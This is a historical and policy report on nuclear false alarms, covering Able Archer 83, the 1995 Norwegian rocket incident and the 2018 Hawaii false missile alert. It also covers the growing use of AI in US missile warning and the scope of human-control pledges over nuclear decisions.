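The Soviet military readied forces for combat as well as gathering intelligence. In each fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany, one squadron had orders to load weapons and be ready to take off within thirty minutes. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. The Warsaw Pact flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than in earlier years. Viktor Yesin, an officer in the Soviet missile forces, later recalled that his units also went on combat alert and received updates on the exercise every six or eight hours, but he said they never came close to launching.

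American analysts missed most of this for several reasons. Soviet aircraft normally stayed on the ground over the holiday, so the suspension of flying did not stand out for a week. Few analysts had been paying attention to the Soviet fear of war, so most had no context for judging what they saw. They also assumed that Soviet units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. The most sensitive signals intelligence did not reach the American warning centre at Boerfink in West Germany because the centre was not on the distribution list.

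### Perroots's advice

Leonard Perroots, later a lieutenant general and head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe. He described his part in a January 1989 letter that the State Department published in 2021. On the morning of 5 November he read the report on East Germany and discussed it with his analysts. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 Soviet fighter-bombers were armed and waiting. Later reporting showed that a squadron at Neuruppin had asked to leave off its electronic jamming pods because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. His analysts took this to mean that the squadron was loading real weapons in a combination it had never carried before.

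Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the activity was probably a reaction to Able Archer. Minter asked whether they should raise the real readiness of American forces. Perroots said they should watch carefully instead, because there was not enough evidence to justify raising it.

Perroots did not know about RYAN, or that the head of the Soviet Air Forces had sent similar orders to the air army in Poland, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The report of those orders arrived on 2 December. Gordievsky later disclosed that KGB analysts expected a Western attack to come from State Orange, the alert state NATO was simulating when Perroots gave his advice. Gordievsky had never heard of the Soviet air alert, so neither man knew enough to connect the alert with RYAN. The Advisory Board concluded that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of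 instinct, not informed guidance".

Perroots spent the next six months raising the matter with anyone he could, but only at "the appropriate classification level". He got the restricted signals reports sent to Boerfink. He also suggested moving the exercise away from the 7 November holiday, because the overlap would always make a real suspension of flying hard to detect. But the most important evidence was in a few very secret reports, and officials struggled to believe that anyone could be seriously alarmed by such a harmless exercise.

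When he retired in 1989, Perroots wrote a letter complaining that the intelligence agencies had never properly dealt with the question. Fritz Ermarth, chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the government's joint assessments, wrote in response that "the failing here was not grave". Ermarth had written the 1984 estimate that dismissed the Soviet alarm. A 1988 estimate had accepted that RYAN reflected high-level fear, but only in an annex with tighter access than the rest of the document. The board was more sympathetic to Perroots, but its report stayed secret until 2015, when the National Security Archive obtained it after a twelve-year effort (National Security Archive, 2015).

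### How frightened was Moscow?

Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought Able Archer might be a real attack, and Perroots's restraint mattered most if they did. The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that the exercise genuinely worried Soviet leaders, though it could not say how deeply. It thought some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It also noted that Soviet commanders had ordered many of the measures in secret, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to frighten Western voters.

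The National Security Archive makes a similar case from Soviet documents, while accepting that there is no evidence of an imminent launch. Eight days after the exercise, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment. This is weak evidence because *Pravda* was also used in the Soviet campaign against the new missiles. An article in a confidential General Staff journal made the same point in February 1984, and its author had less reason to try to influence foreign readers. The article attributed the judgement to Western observers, but the Archive suspects that this was a safe way to make the criticism. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Central Committee's defence department, remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" with someone always on duty at night.

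Miles thinks the episode has become a myth. He argues that the best evidence of Soviet fear has to come from Warsaw Pact records, and that these mostly show little alarm. East Germany's military knew much of the exercise script in advance, and reported that the nuclear part served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak military intelligence report gave Able Archer barely more than a page. Gelii Batenin, of the Soviet General Staff, said that the Soviet military listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and believed it would recognise a real order. If he was right, the Soviet military could check NATO's intentions directly, without relying on indirect signs such as blood bank activity. However, NATO had just changed its message formats, which might have made a real order harder to identify.

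Miles also quotes a Kremlin adviser who said of the wider campaign that "we scared our own people". Miles doubts that the aircraft in Perroots's letter were carrying nuclear weapons. The letter does not prove that they were, but he discusses only the jamming pods fitted to the alert aircraft. The Neuruppin squadron had to leave its pods off, which is stronger evidence of an unusual load.

Both sides cite Yesin. Miles quotes him as saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear strike. In the interview the Archive published, he went on to say that they "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a real strike. His testimony could fairly support either account, because he thought an attack very unlikely but put his missiles on alert anyway.

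The evidence for a general Soviet fear of American attack is stronger than the evidence for panic over Able Archer 83. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Andropov was probably the only Soviet leader he had served who believed that an attack could come at any moment. Yet in 1981 Andropov had told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, adding "Maybe I am wrong". In November 1983 he was gravely ill and ran the country from a hospital bed. The available Politburo minutes mention neither the exercise nor any fear of attack, but this is weak evidence if he made the important decisions at his bedside.

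Much of the disagreement may also come from differences in what officials in Moscow knew. Officers who followed the exercise directly tended to recall it as routine or merely tense. The alarm is clearest in the KGB, whose headquarters had spent two years asking for signs of war. Andrian Danilevich, an adviser to the General Staff, said the KGB exaggerated the danger because it did not understand military affairs.

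### Would better information have helped?

At the end of his letter, Perroots asked what might have happened if the Americans had started preparing their forces as a precaution. He also admitted that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known in November what he learned later. More information could have led him to a better or worse decision, depending on what he learned.

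If he had received only the report from Poland, he would have had evidence that two Soviet air forces were arming at once, one apparently with nuclear weapons, and no explanation except hostility. He might then have told Minter to raise readiness. American aircraft would have begun real preparations while NATO was simulating State Orange, which is what KGB analysts had told their stations to expect before an attack. On the Archive's account, this could have been very dangerous. On Miles's account, Soviet officers would still have been listening for a release order that never came, but they would have had to explain real American preparations.

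An officer who knew about RYAN would have had another explanation, that the Soviet forces were arming because they feared an attack. That would have been a good reason to avoid any sudden move. But the Soviets might also have struck first, since their doctrine favoured doing so when a NATO attack seemed imminent. The officer could reasonably have argued for taking no action or for quietly protecting his aircraft.

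Earlier information would have been more useful. If NATO's planners had known in the summer of 1983 that the KGB expected an attack disguised as an exercise, they could have dropped the staged climb through the alert levels, kept dummy warheads in the hangars or moved the dates, all without having to decide under pressure. Washington could also have assured Moscow that nobody intended to attack. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that it should do so because the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked". The State Department's editors could not establish what had prompted him.

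Having information did not guarantee that anyone would act on it. By May 1984, American analysts knew of KGB orders to look for a first strike and of the air alert during Able Archer, but they still wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Their evidence included the absence of wider Soviet mobilisation and an obvious Soviet motive for propaganda. The board mainly objected that the analysts had settled on one answer while admitting that they knew little about how the Kremlin made decisions.

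The board recommended setting out the main possible explanations and weighing each by the probability that it is correct and the harm that would result from wrongly rejecting it. Analysts who see only a one-in-ten chance that the fear is genuine should still take precautions if wrongly dismissing it would do more than nine times as much harm as wrongly believing it. A small precaution, such as moving an exercise by a few weeks, easily meets this condition. Cancelling the Pershing deployment would have been a much larger concession, and if the scare was propaganda, it would have given Moscow what it wanted. Analysts could therefore have recommended moving an exercise and opposed cancelling the deployment without agreeing on whether the fear was real.

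In June 1984 William Casey, the CIA director, sent Reagan a list of Soviet preparations and noted that many of them were too costly to be bluster. Reagan called the events "really scary". But his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was.

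## Notices that did not reach the people on duty: Norway 1995 and Hawaii 2018

A government that fears others will misread its exercises or test launches can announce them beforehand. In early 1984, after the Soviet alert over NATO's Able Archer exercise, British officials drafted a proposal for NATO to routinely tell Moscow about exercises involving nuclear weapons. Chatham House reports that NATO now declares all its exercises. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, an office in each capital with a fast, secure link to the other. Under a 1988 agreement, each tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile.

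These arrangements carry messages between governments, but somebody still has to pass them on to the people on duty. In January 1995 a Norwegian notice never reached the Russian radar crews. In January 2018 an officer in Hawaii warned the whole state of a missile attack because, he said, he did not know he was taking part in a drill.

### Norway, 25 January 1995

Norwegian and American scientists planned to launch a Black Brant XII research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. As before every launch, they asked the Norwegian foreign ministry to notify neighbouring countries. On 21 December 1994 the ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo and asked them to inform their governments.

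The letter said that one Black Brant and two small weather rockets might go up on any day from 15 January to 10 February, between five in the morning and noon. It described the Black Brant as a four-stage rocket and gave coordinates for where each stage would probably come down. It also said "No reply to this note is necessary", so the Norwegians had no way to tell whether anyone in Moscow had read it.

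The news had to pass from the Russian embassy to the foreign ministry in Moscow, then to the General Staff and then to the radar crews. Nobody has established where it stopped. The usual explanation is that the Russian foreign ministry made an error and never told the military. The US senator Pat Roberts said that the letter "got lost in the mail". Officials may instead have filed it as routine. According to the Nuclear Museum, Norway had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, and the letter did not mention that this one was much bigger than the earlier ones. Norway and Russia needed a better route for notices if the letter went astray, or a more explicit letter if officials read it and saw nothing unusual.

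On 25 January the radar station at Olenegorsk, in north-western Russia, detected the rocket. Its first stage came from a retired American tactical missile, which gave it far more range than earlier Norwegian rockets. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the altitude and distance seemed to match a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. The station reported a possible attack.

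In 1983 Petrov had doubted his alarm partly because five missiles were too few for an American first strike. A single missile was less reassuring in 1995, because the Russians considered that it might explode high above them and blind their radars with an electromagnetic pulse before the main attack. Two Russian warning satellites were working normally. They watched the missile fields in the United States, so they could show that no land-based attack had begun, but they probably could not have seen a submarine launch off Norway.

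Several scholars say that President Boris Yeltsin heard of the alarm within minutes and received the Cheget, the briefcase through which a Russian president can authorise a nuclear launch. Meanwhile, Russian observers worked out that the rocket was flying away from their territory. It came down 24 minutes after launch, according to doc.surf's *Norwegian rocket incident*, a copy of an online encyclopedia article. The same article claims that submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for retaliation, but this claim needs better evidence. Russia has published too little for anyone to say with confidence who knew what, and exactly when.

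Writers disagree about how close the danger was. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* repeats the common view that it was one of the world's closest brushes with nuclear war. Chatham House, more cautiously, reports a version in which officials staged the activation of the briefcase the next day to let Yeltsin show how ready his forces were. It also quotes Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet command officer, who wrote that the briefcase is no "nuclear button" because it only conveys permission, and the military must still carry out the launch. There is good evidence that the radar crew took the rocket for a possible missile, but much weaker evidence that Russia's leaders came near to firing.

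Relations with the West were calm. In 1994 Russia had reached agreements with the United States, Britain and China to stop aiming nuclear missiles at one another. Anyone in Moscow judging the alarm probably thought an attack unlikely from the start. But no published record shows that this influenced a decision, and the alarm still rose through the system. Crews in the north also had reason for suspicion, because an American submarine had collided with a Russian one in the Arctic in 1993. If the same track had appeared in late 1983, the leaders would have had no more time to decide and would have been much more likely to expect an attack.

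The letter would have helped the radar crew, but it gave a broad launch window of seven hours a day over 27 days, or 189 hours in all, for three rockets. An officer who feared deception, as the KGB did in the early 1980s, could have objected that an attacker might fire during that window. The coordinates would have partly answered this objection, because the crew could have compared the rocket's path with the announced one, and a missile heading for Moscow would soon have left that path. A telephone call on the morning of the launch would have helped more than the letter.

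The 1988 agreement did not cover the launch, because it deals with ballistic missiles and Norway is not a party to it. Chatham House notes that Norway and Russia have never had a link like the one between the risk reduction centres. The Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement, calls for members to announce ballistic missile and space launches, but does not clearly cover research rockets that never reach orbit. Even with a complete set of agreements, each country would still depend on its own procedures, such as STRATCOM's rules for scheduled foreign launches, to get notices to the people on duty.

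### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

North Korea fired about 35 ballistic missiles in 2016 and 2017, and Hawaii became the first American state to prepare its public for an attack. Major General Arthur Logan, who directed the state's emergency management agency, told senators in *Hawai’i False Missile Alert* (Logan, 2018) that a North Korean missile would take about 20 minutes to arrive. Working out its target would take about five minutes, leaving the state about 15. His staff had practised their missile checklist 26 times before 13 January 2018.

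*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented the first findings of an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks. The night supervisor wanted to surprise the incoming day shift with a drill at eight in the morning, because it is hard to respond well during a change of shift. He mentioned it to the day supervisor only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing shift, and so was not in the watch centre when it began.

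At about 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the watch centre, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, and played a recording over the speaker. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle was the text of a live alert, including "this is not a drill". The FCC concluded that the supervisor had departed from the agency's drill script. The state's investigator, Oliveira (2018), wrote in *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* that the supervisor had taken the recording from the checklist manual, and recommended removing "this is not a drill" from it. If Oliveira is right, any supervisor who followed the manual might have made the same recording.

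Most of the staff understood that it was a drill. The officer at the alert terminal opened a menu that listed test and live alerts together, and chose the live missile alert. The prompt to confirm that he wanted to send "this Alert" had the same wording for tests and live alerts, and he clicked yes. At 8:07 phones and televisions across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming missile.

Governor David Ige first said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button", according to Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018). But the officer wrote in a statement that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", had not recognised the caller's voice, and had sent the alert because he believed the threat was real. The FCC could not question him about this because he refused to speak to its investigators, though Wiley noted that he had correctly remembered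 a phrase from the recording. Oliveira found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before, which was a good reason to keep him away from the terminal but also makes his account more believable. The state dismissed him.

A clearer menu might have stopped the employee who sent the Hawaii alert if he had picked the wrong line by accident, but not if he believed the attack was real and meant to send a live alert.

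The officer had only a voice on the telephone, which was less than a real attack should have produced. Harris (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, explained that the state cannot detect launches itself. Admiral Harry Harris, then head of Pacific Command, said that the state should receive a real warning from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, while Pacific Command separately confirms the launch. But the state agency's checklist made sending the public alert step three and contacting FEMA step nine, at least five minutes in. With 15 minutes available, there was a case for warning people first, but this order meant that nobody had to notice that FEMA had sent no warning before the alert went out.

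### The 38 minutes

Pacific Command had no sign of a launch, but its operations centre could not receive text alerts and so did not directly see the alert on Hawaii's phones. The table combines the accounts by Wiley, Harris and Oliveira, whose times differ by a minute or two in places.

| Time | State agency | Pacific Command | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:07 | One officer sends the live alert | Has detected no launch | Warning of an incoming missile |
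| 8:08–8:09 | Staff see the alert on their own phones; Logan tells the governor that it is false | – | No correction |
| 8:10 | Logan contacts Pacific Command | Knows there has been no launch | No correction |
| 8:12–8:13 | Stops the alert from reaching more phones | – | No all-clear |
| 8:19–8:20 | Posts a correction on Twitter | – | A local news app and Twitter followers get the news |
| 8:23 | Posts on Facebook | Emails the media that it has detected no threat | More people hear through the media |
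| 8:30 | Gets through to FEMA | – | Still no official correction by text alert |
| 8:45 | Sends a correction by phone and television | – | Correction through the original channels |

By 8:10 both the agency and the military knew that the alert was false. According to KSL's *Tick tock of terror*, a missile launched in time to justify the alert would have landed at about 8:19. The agency had still not told the public by then that the alert was false.

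The agency had planned for a real attack and for a drill, but not for sending an alert by mistake. It had no prepared message for withdrawing an alert, and its cancel command only stopped further copies from going out. A review by the Hawaii Department of Defense (2018) found that this lack of preparation was the main cause of the delay. Staff also believed, wrongly, that they had to consult FEMA before sending a correction. Their first call did not get through, and when they reached FEMA at 8:30, everyone agreed on the correction within 45 seconds. Sending the message took another 15 minutes. The agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear". Oliveira concluded that writing one in the previous two months would have prevented the delay.

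Congested telephone lines made things worse. Agency staff had access to a priority calling service, but none reported using it, according to the FCC's final report, quoted in NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018). The governor could not post on Twitter sooner because he did not know his password. Three days after the Hawaii alert, the Japanese broadcaster NHK also sent a false missile alert, which it corrected within five minutes, according to CSIS's *False “Inbound Missile” Alerts in Hawaii and Japan* (2018).

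### Labels, second signatures and shared calls

None of the missing information was secret. Norway had notified foreign governments, and the two supervisors in Hawaii had discussed the drill minutes before it began. In Russia, several offices each had to pass the notice on. In Hawaii, the supervisor running the drill deliberately gave the officers no warning and relied on one repeated word at the start to identify it as a drill.

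WLRN (2018) reported that the FCC advised dropping "this is not a drill" from exercises, and Oliveira proposed saying "this is a drill" instead. The phrase for real alerts is useful only if staff never hear it in drills. A spoken label also lasts only a few seconds. In March 1980, advance notice and test lights helped NORAD's staff recognise stray test data. Advance notice makes a drill less realistic, and the Hawaiian supervisor wanted a realistic one, but the FCC found that other emergency agencies normally schedule their drills.

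The agency also introduced a rule that two people must approve every alert and test. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told senators on the FCC's behalf that a second sign-off would have prevented the false alert, because only one officer believed the attack was real. That is probably true here, but the rule gives less protection when both people rely on the same faulty message. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", a second officer might well have approved the alert too. The extra check also takes time. Logan said the agency was working on a second authentication step in the software but would use it only for very specific alerts, such as missile warnings, because it added complexity.

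Two other changes gave staff information from outside their own centres. Pacific Command asked Hawaii to email its public alerts to the operations centre, so that watch staff would see a false one as soon as it went out. Pacific Command also added the state agency to the classified conference call on which it confirms missile launches to other command centres. An officer in Hawaii who hears of an attack can now expect two messages, one from FEMA and one from the military, and if only one arrives, has a reason to stop and check.

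## AI in the US warning system and the rule of human control

Unlike the officer in Hawaii, who acted on a recorded voice, the American officers who watch for missiles mostly act on what software shows them, and have done so since the Cold War. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an overview for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, explains that early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, while human operators interpret the results. Traditional detection software applies tests that engineers wrote in advance, such as whether a source of heat is bright enough and moves as a missile would.

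In machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, and it adjusts its own settings until it sorts them correctly. The program may be more accurate than one with hand-written rules, but its engineers usually cannot list the tests it applies. Petrov distrusted his alert in 1983 partly because he knew what checks his computer applied. An officer using a learned program might know how often it had been right in trials, but would find it harder to say what was odd about a particular alarm.

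### What the tools take in and give out

The Pentagon has put some of these tools into service and has only asked companies to propose others.

| Tool | Status | What it takes in | What it gives out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based launch detection | In service since the Cold War | Infrared and radar signals | Tracks and alarms for watch officers to assess |
| NORAD's Pathfinder | Prototype | Military and civilian radar data | A combined picture of aircraft near North America |
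| Northrop Grumman's false-track software | In development in 2024 | An object's speed, shape and altitude | A judgement on whether the object is probably a missile |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Call for proposals, September 2026 | Video, satellite images, radar, other sensors, maps and classified intelligence | Displays, alerts with confidence scores, and data for other machines |

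NORAD developed Pathfinder with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Pathfinder merges readings from separate radar networks, and NORAD has presented it as a way to use data that older systems discarded. It deals mainly with aircraft, so it matters little in the first minutes of a ballistic missile alarm.

Northrop Grumman's software for the Space Force comes closer to that alarm. It is meant to remove false tracks so that operators can concentrate on credible ones. A false track is a path the computer draws by joining readings that do not come from a missile. A stricter filter removes more false tracks but is also more likely to discard a real missile's track, so the people who set it have to decide how much of each error to accept.

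Agahi suggests that AI could also compare a launch's infrared signature with those of past launches and look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest faulty equipment. The second use might have helped Petrov if engineers had trained the program on sunlight reflected from clouds. Neither would have caught the false alarms of June 1980, when the sensors were working but a chip corrupted NORAD's outgoing messages. Signature matching might have made things worse in 1995, because the Norwegian research rocket used the first stage of a retired American missile. A program could have identified the engine correctly and strengthened the Russian crew's suspicion.

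### The 2026 request for a threat engine

The most ambitious of the tools is not yet a product. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for proposals that closed on 24 September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for software that would turn scattered data into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It said existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping threat models current.

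Data must reach the display within five seconds of arriving, and preferably within two. In Blair's reconstruction, watch teams have about three minutes to state their confidence in an alarm. If the software did much of the comparing in five seconds, officers could spend more of those three minutes questioning the result. Their superiors could instead use the time saved to brief the president sooner, and the officers would then have no more time for questioning than before.

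The DIU wants the software to attribute events to "specific threat actors, platforms, or patterns" and to uncover "predictive threat behaviors". A satellite can detect something hot rising from a particular place, but identifying who launched it and predicting what they will do next requires a judgment about strategic intent. The software would draw on classified intelligence reports to make that judgment.

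The alerts are meant to support three modes of use. An analyst could approve each alert, a person could supervise the process and step in when necessary, or the alerts could feed automated workflows without individual approval. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) discusses the request in the context of missile defence in Ukraine and Iran, where operators must decide within moments how to use scarce interceptors. An automated workflow is easier to justify there than in a warning chain that ends with the president. The request covers space and missile threats in general and does not specify which users would get which mode.

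The DIU also requires the software to show its reasoning, its confidence and the origin of its data. These requirements are sensible, but a confidence score is hard to check for a nuclear attack. A score is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten alerts scored at 90 per cent turn out to be real. Engineers can check this against missile tests and regional wars, but they have no nuclear missile attacks to check it against. The DIU will favour companies that can use synthetic data or simulations, but a simulated attack reflects its designers' assumptions about how an enemy would behave. Petrov's instructors assumed that an American strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and software trained on their scenarios might have doubted any smaller attack.

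The DIU gave no price in its description and asked shortlisted companies to estimate their costs. Larger sums are going into missile defence. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, says that satellite tracking and new interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" to counter faster and more manoeuvrable weapons. In late 2025 and early 2026, it awarded twenty agreements to twelve companies for interceptors based in orbit, and it plans to demonstrate the interceptors by 2028. Hitting a missile soon after launch requires an early judgement of what it is, although these interceptors would not carry out a nuclear order.

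### How far has AI entered nuclear command?

Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. In the same article, he quoted General Cotton telling senators in March 2025 that STRATCOM "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. It is hard to see how STRATCOM could do this without using AI in some part of its decision procedures. The two statements are compatible only if "directly" refers to a narrow set of uses, such as recommending a strike or helping to transmit the order.

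Cotton had made similar remarks about NC3 itself. According to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems*, he thought AI would bring strategic advantages to these systems but wanted to keep a human in the loop, which he presented partly as a way to "maximize the adoption of these capabilities".

Other analysts think AI has already begun to enter the nuclear system. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists American nuclear and related systems where AI "may have been and are being integrated". They include a communications terminal for bomber crews, diagnostics for NC3 equipment, sensor pods on B-52 bombers, and OpenAI models at the national laboratories. The list mixes official documents with industry and media reports, and many of the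 uses are far removed from a launch decision. For example, software that predicts when a radio will fail provides no information about what an enemy is doing.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast with former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command, control and early warning. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argued in June 2026 that the United States was "hurtling toward" a nuclear arsenal that uses AI.

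Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, were calmer in an interview with War on the Rocks (2026). They said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Some nuclear work was continuing, they added, such as protecting NC3 from cyberattack. Vaddi's account helps to explain the low priority. He recalled nuclear officials asking why they needed to talk about AI when they already had so many other problems, including the size of the arsenal and delayed modernisation programmes.

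Much of the disagreement arises because writers draw the boundary of the nuclear system differently. There is fairly good evidence for AI in supporting roles, such as maintenance and network security, but the evidence for AI in missile warning consists mainly of tools in development and requests for more. None of these writers describes a system in which AI authorises a launch. A more advanced project could be classified, but that possibility is not evidence that one exists.

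The official position is no clearer. Saalman found that the Trump administration released no nuclear posture review in 2025, so the 2022 review was still the latest detailed statement when her survey appeared in February 2026. Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that Admiral Correll, who now leads STRATCOM, spoke at its annual Deterrence Symposium and described modernising NC3 and "integrating artificial intelligence and autonomous systems" as parts of one large effort. In the reported remarks, he did not say whether the AI would go into NC3.

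### China and Russia

China's government says less about these systems, so outsiders depend heavily on technical journals and industry reports. Saalman finds signs of AI supporting decision-making and situational awareness in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms. She cites a 2024 report for the US-based China Aerospace Studies Institute, which describes a growing network of radars and warning satellites that send data to joint theatre command posts. Nuclear launch orders, however, would probably go directly from the top military leadership to the launch units. If this is right, some of the staff who assess missile warnings may also be running a conventional campaign, and would assess the warnings with that campaign's intelligence and expectations in mind.

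Some Chinese scholars hope that AI will make intentions easier to read. According to Saalman, a 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when nuclear states distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. Other Chinese experts fear that AI will weaken deterrence and speed up escalation. Shanahan explains one way this could happen. If AI could reliably track mobile launchers or submerged submarines, the country that owned them might conclude that it could no longer retaliate after a first strike. Another country that used such tracking only for warning would then look as if it were preparing to attack.

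There is much less evidence on Russia. ChinaTalk's introduction to the podcast says that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. This argument usually starts with Perimeter, the Soviet-era retaliation system. As Yarynich described it, Perimeter works from fixed conditions and needs no machine learning. Outsiders can therefore learn about Russia's fear of losing its leaders from his description, but very little about its use of modern AI.

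### The indirect route

Shanahan thinks direct integration of AI into nuclear systems can be limited fairly easily, and worries more about AI in intelligence, conventional weapons and ordinary office software. He considers its spread into systems adjacent to the nuclear ones "all but certain". An error in those adjacent systems can reach nuclear decision-makers through several steps.

Suppose an image-recognition program built to help conventional forces find targets mistakes a convoy of lorries for mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst includes the launcher count in a report, and a colleague uses a language model to condense that report and thirty others into one page. STRATCOM's commander reads there that an adversary is dispersing its nuclear forces, a serious strategic warning sign because launchers away from their base are harder to destroy. Every program in the formal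 NC3 system has worked correctly, but the commander may not know that software counted the lorries or wrote the summary.

The commander then already considers an attack more likely when a satellite alarm arrives. Under NORAD's two-out-of-three rule, as Blair described it, the misread convoy could count as one of the two positive signs.

Software that combines intelligence with sensor data, as the DIU's would, adds a risk of counting the same evidence twice. The illustrative figures for Petrov's alarm show how large this effect could be. They were a prior of 1 in a million, a likelihood ratio of 9,900 for the satellite alarm and a ratio of 50 for alarming intelligence.

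- If the intelligence counts once, the odds of an attack are 0.000001 × 9,900 × 50 = 0.495, a probability of about 33 per cent.
- If the software's score already includes the intelligence and the commander, who has read the same reports, adds it again, the odds are 0.495 × 50 = 24.75, a probability of about 96 per cent.

The commander reasons correctly from the information on the screen, and the error comes from not knowing what went into the score. The DIU's requirement to show where data came from could reveal the overlap, if an officer had time to look.

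An adversary could also use this route on purpose. Shanahan mentions faked audio or video of leaders' statements, and disinformation written by language models to distort strategic warning indicators. In 1983 the KGB's stations produced misleading indicators about NATO without outside interference. Someone who knew which signs an intelligence agency counted could now fake them easily and in large numbers.

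Scharre and Depp's finding that nuclear AI is a low priority for the Pentagon offers limited reassurance, because its higher priorities, intelligence analysis and planning, are the activities through which AI would influence nuclear decisions indirectly. The official rules for these activities are also looser. Saalman notes that the United States promises "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. Some missiles, including China's DF-26, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a program that identifies conventional targets may also be tracking nuclear ones.

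### The Minab school strike

The 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran is the most prominent recent example of AI in conventional targeting. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi gives these figures and cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them.

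There is good evidence that AI played a part in the war. Agahi reports that the US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly shortened the targeting process, and Scharre and Depp also say that the Pentagon used it for intelligence analysis and planning. But these reports do not establish that AI had any part in choosing the school. A wrong or outdated record of a building's use could mislead an analyst working by hand as easily as a program.

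Investigators would need to show that software had proposed the building as a target, or approved it as a military one, and that officers had relied on this before they could attribute the strike to AI. Faulty data alone would point to a failure in how the military keeps its records and how often it checks them against recent images. Speed could contribute to either failure, because staff who approve more targets have less time to check each one. Without evidence on these points, we can infer little from the strike about how often AI misleads commanders.

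### What the human-control rules cover

All the main official texts on AI and nuclear weapons promise some form of human control, but they differ on which actions this covers. In the table, "feeding information" means work that informs a decision, such as filtering sensor data or summarising intelligence.

| Text | What people must control | Does it cover feeding information? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
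| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes, if the action is "critical" | US policy |
| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if the action is "critical" | Political pledge |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Non-binding statement |
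| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions | No | Statement of policy in law |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably, if they include warning systems | Non-binding resolution |

The two 2022 texts are the broadest national pledges. The United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that their paper never mentions AI. He adds that the State Department put the same commitment into its draft declaration on military AI, but removed every reference to nuclear weapons before publishing it.

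Neither text defines "critical" or "involvement". If a program discards a satellite signal as a false track, no officer sees it, and the governments have not said whether that is a critical action. If the program passes the signal on and an officer reads its assessment aloud on a conference call, a person has clearly taken part, even if the officer had no way to question the assessment. People took part at every stage of the June 1980 alarms, but random numbers still led SAC to order its crews to start their engines.

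President Biden and President Xi agreed on a narrower formula, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). A president who ordered a strike because of a mistaken AI summary would still satisfy this formula. The statement matters because it was a rare public commitment from China on this subject, but China has since become vaguer. According to Saalman, a 2025 Chinese government white paper on arms control returned to an older phrase about human control over "relevant weapon systems", without specifying nuclear weapons.

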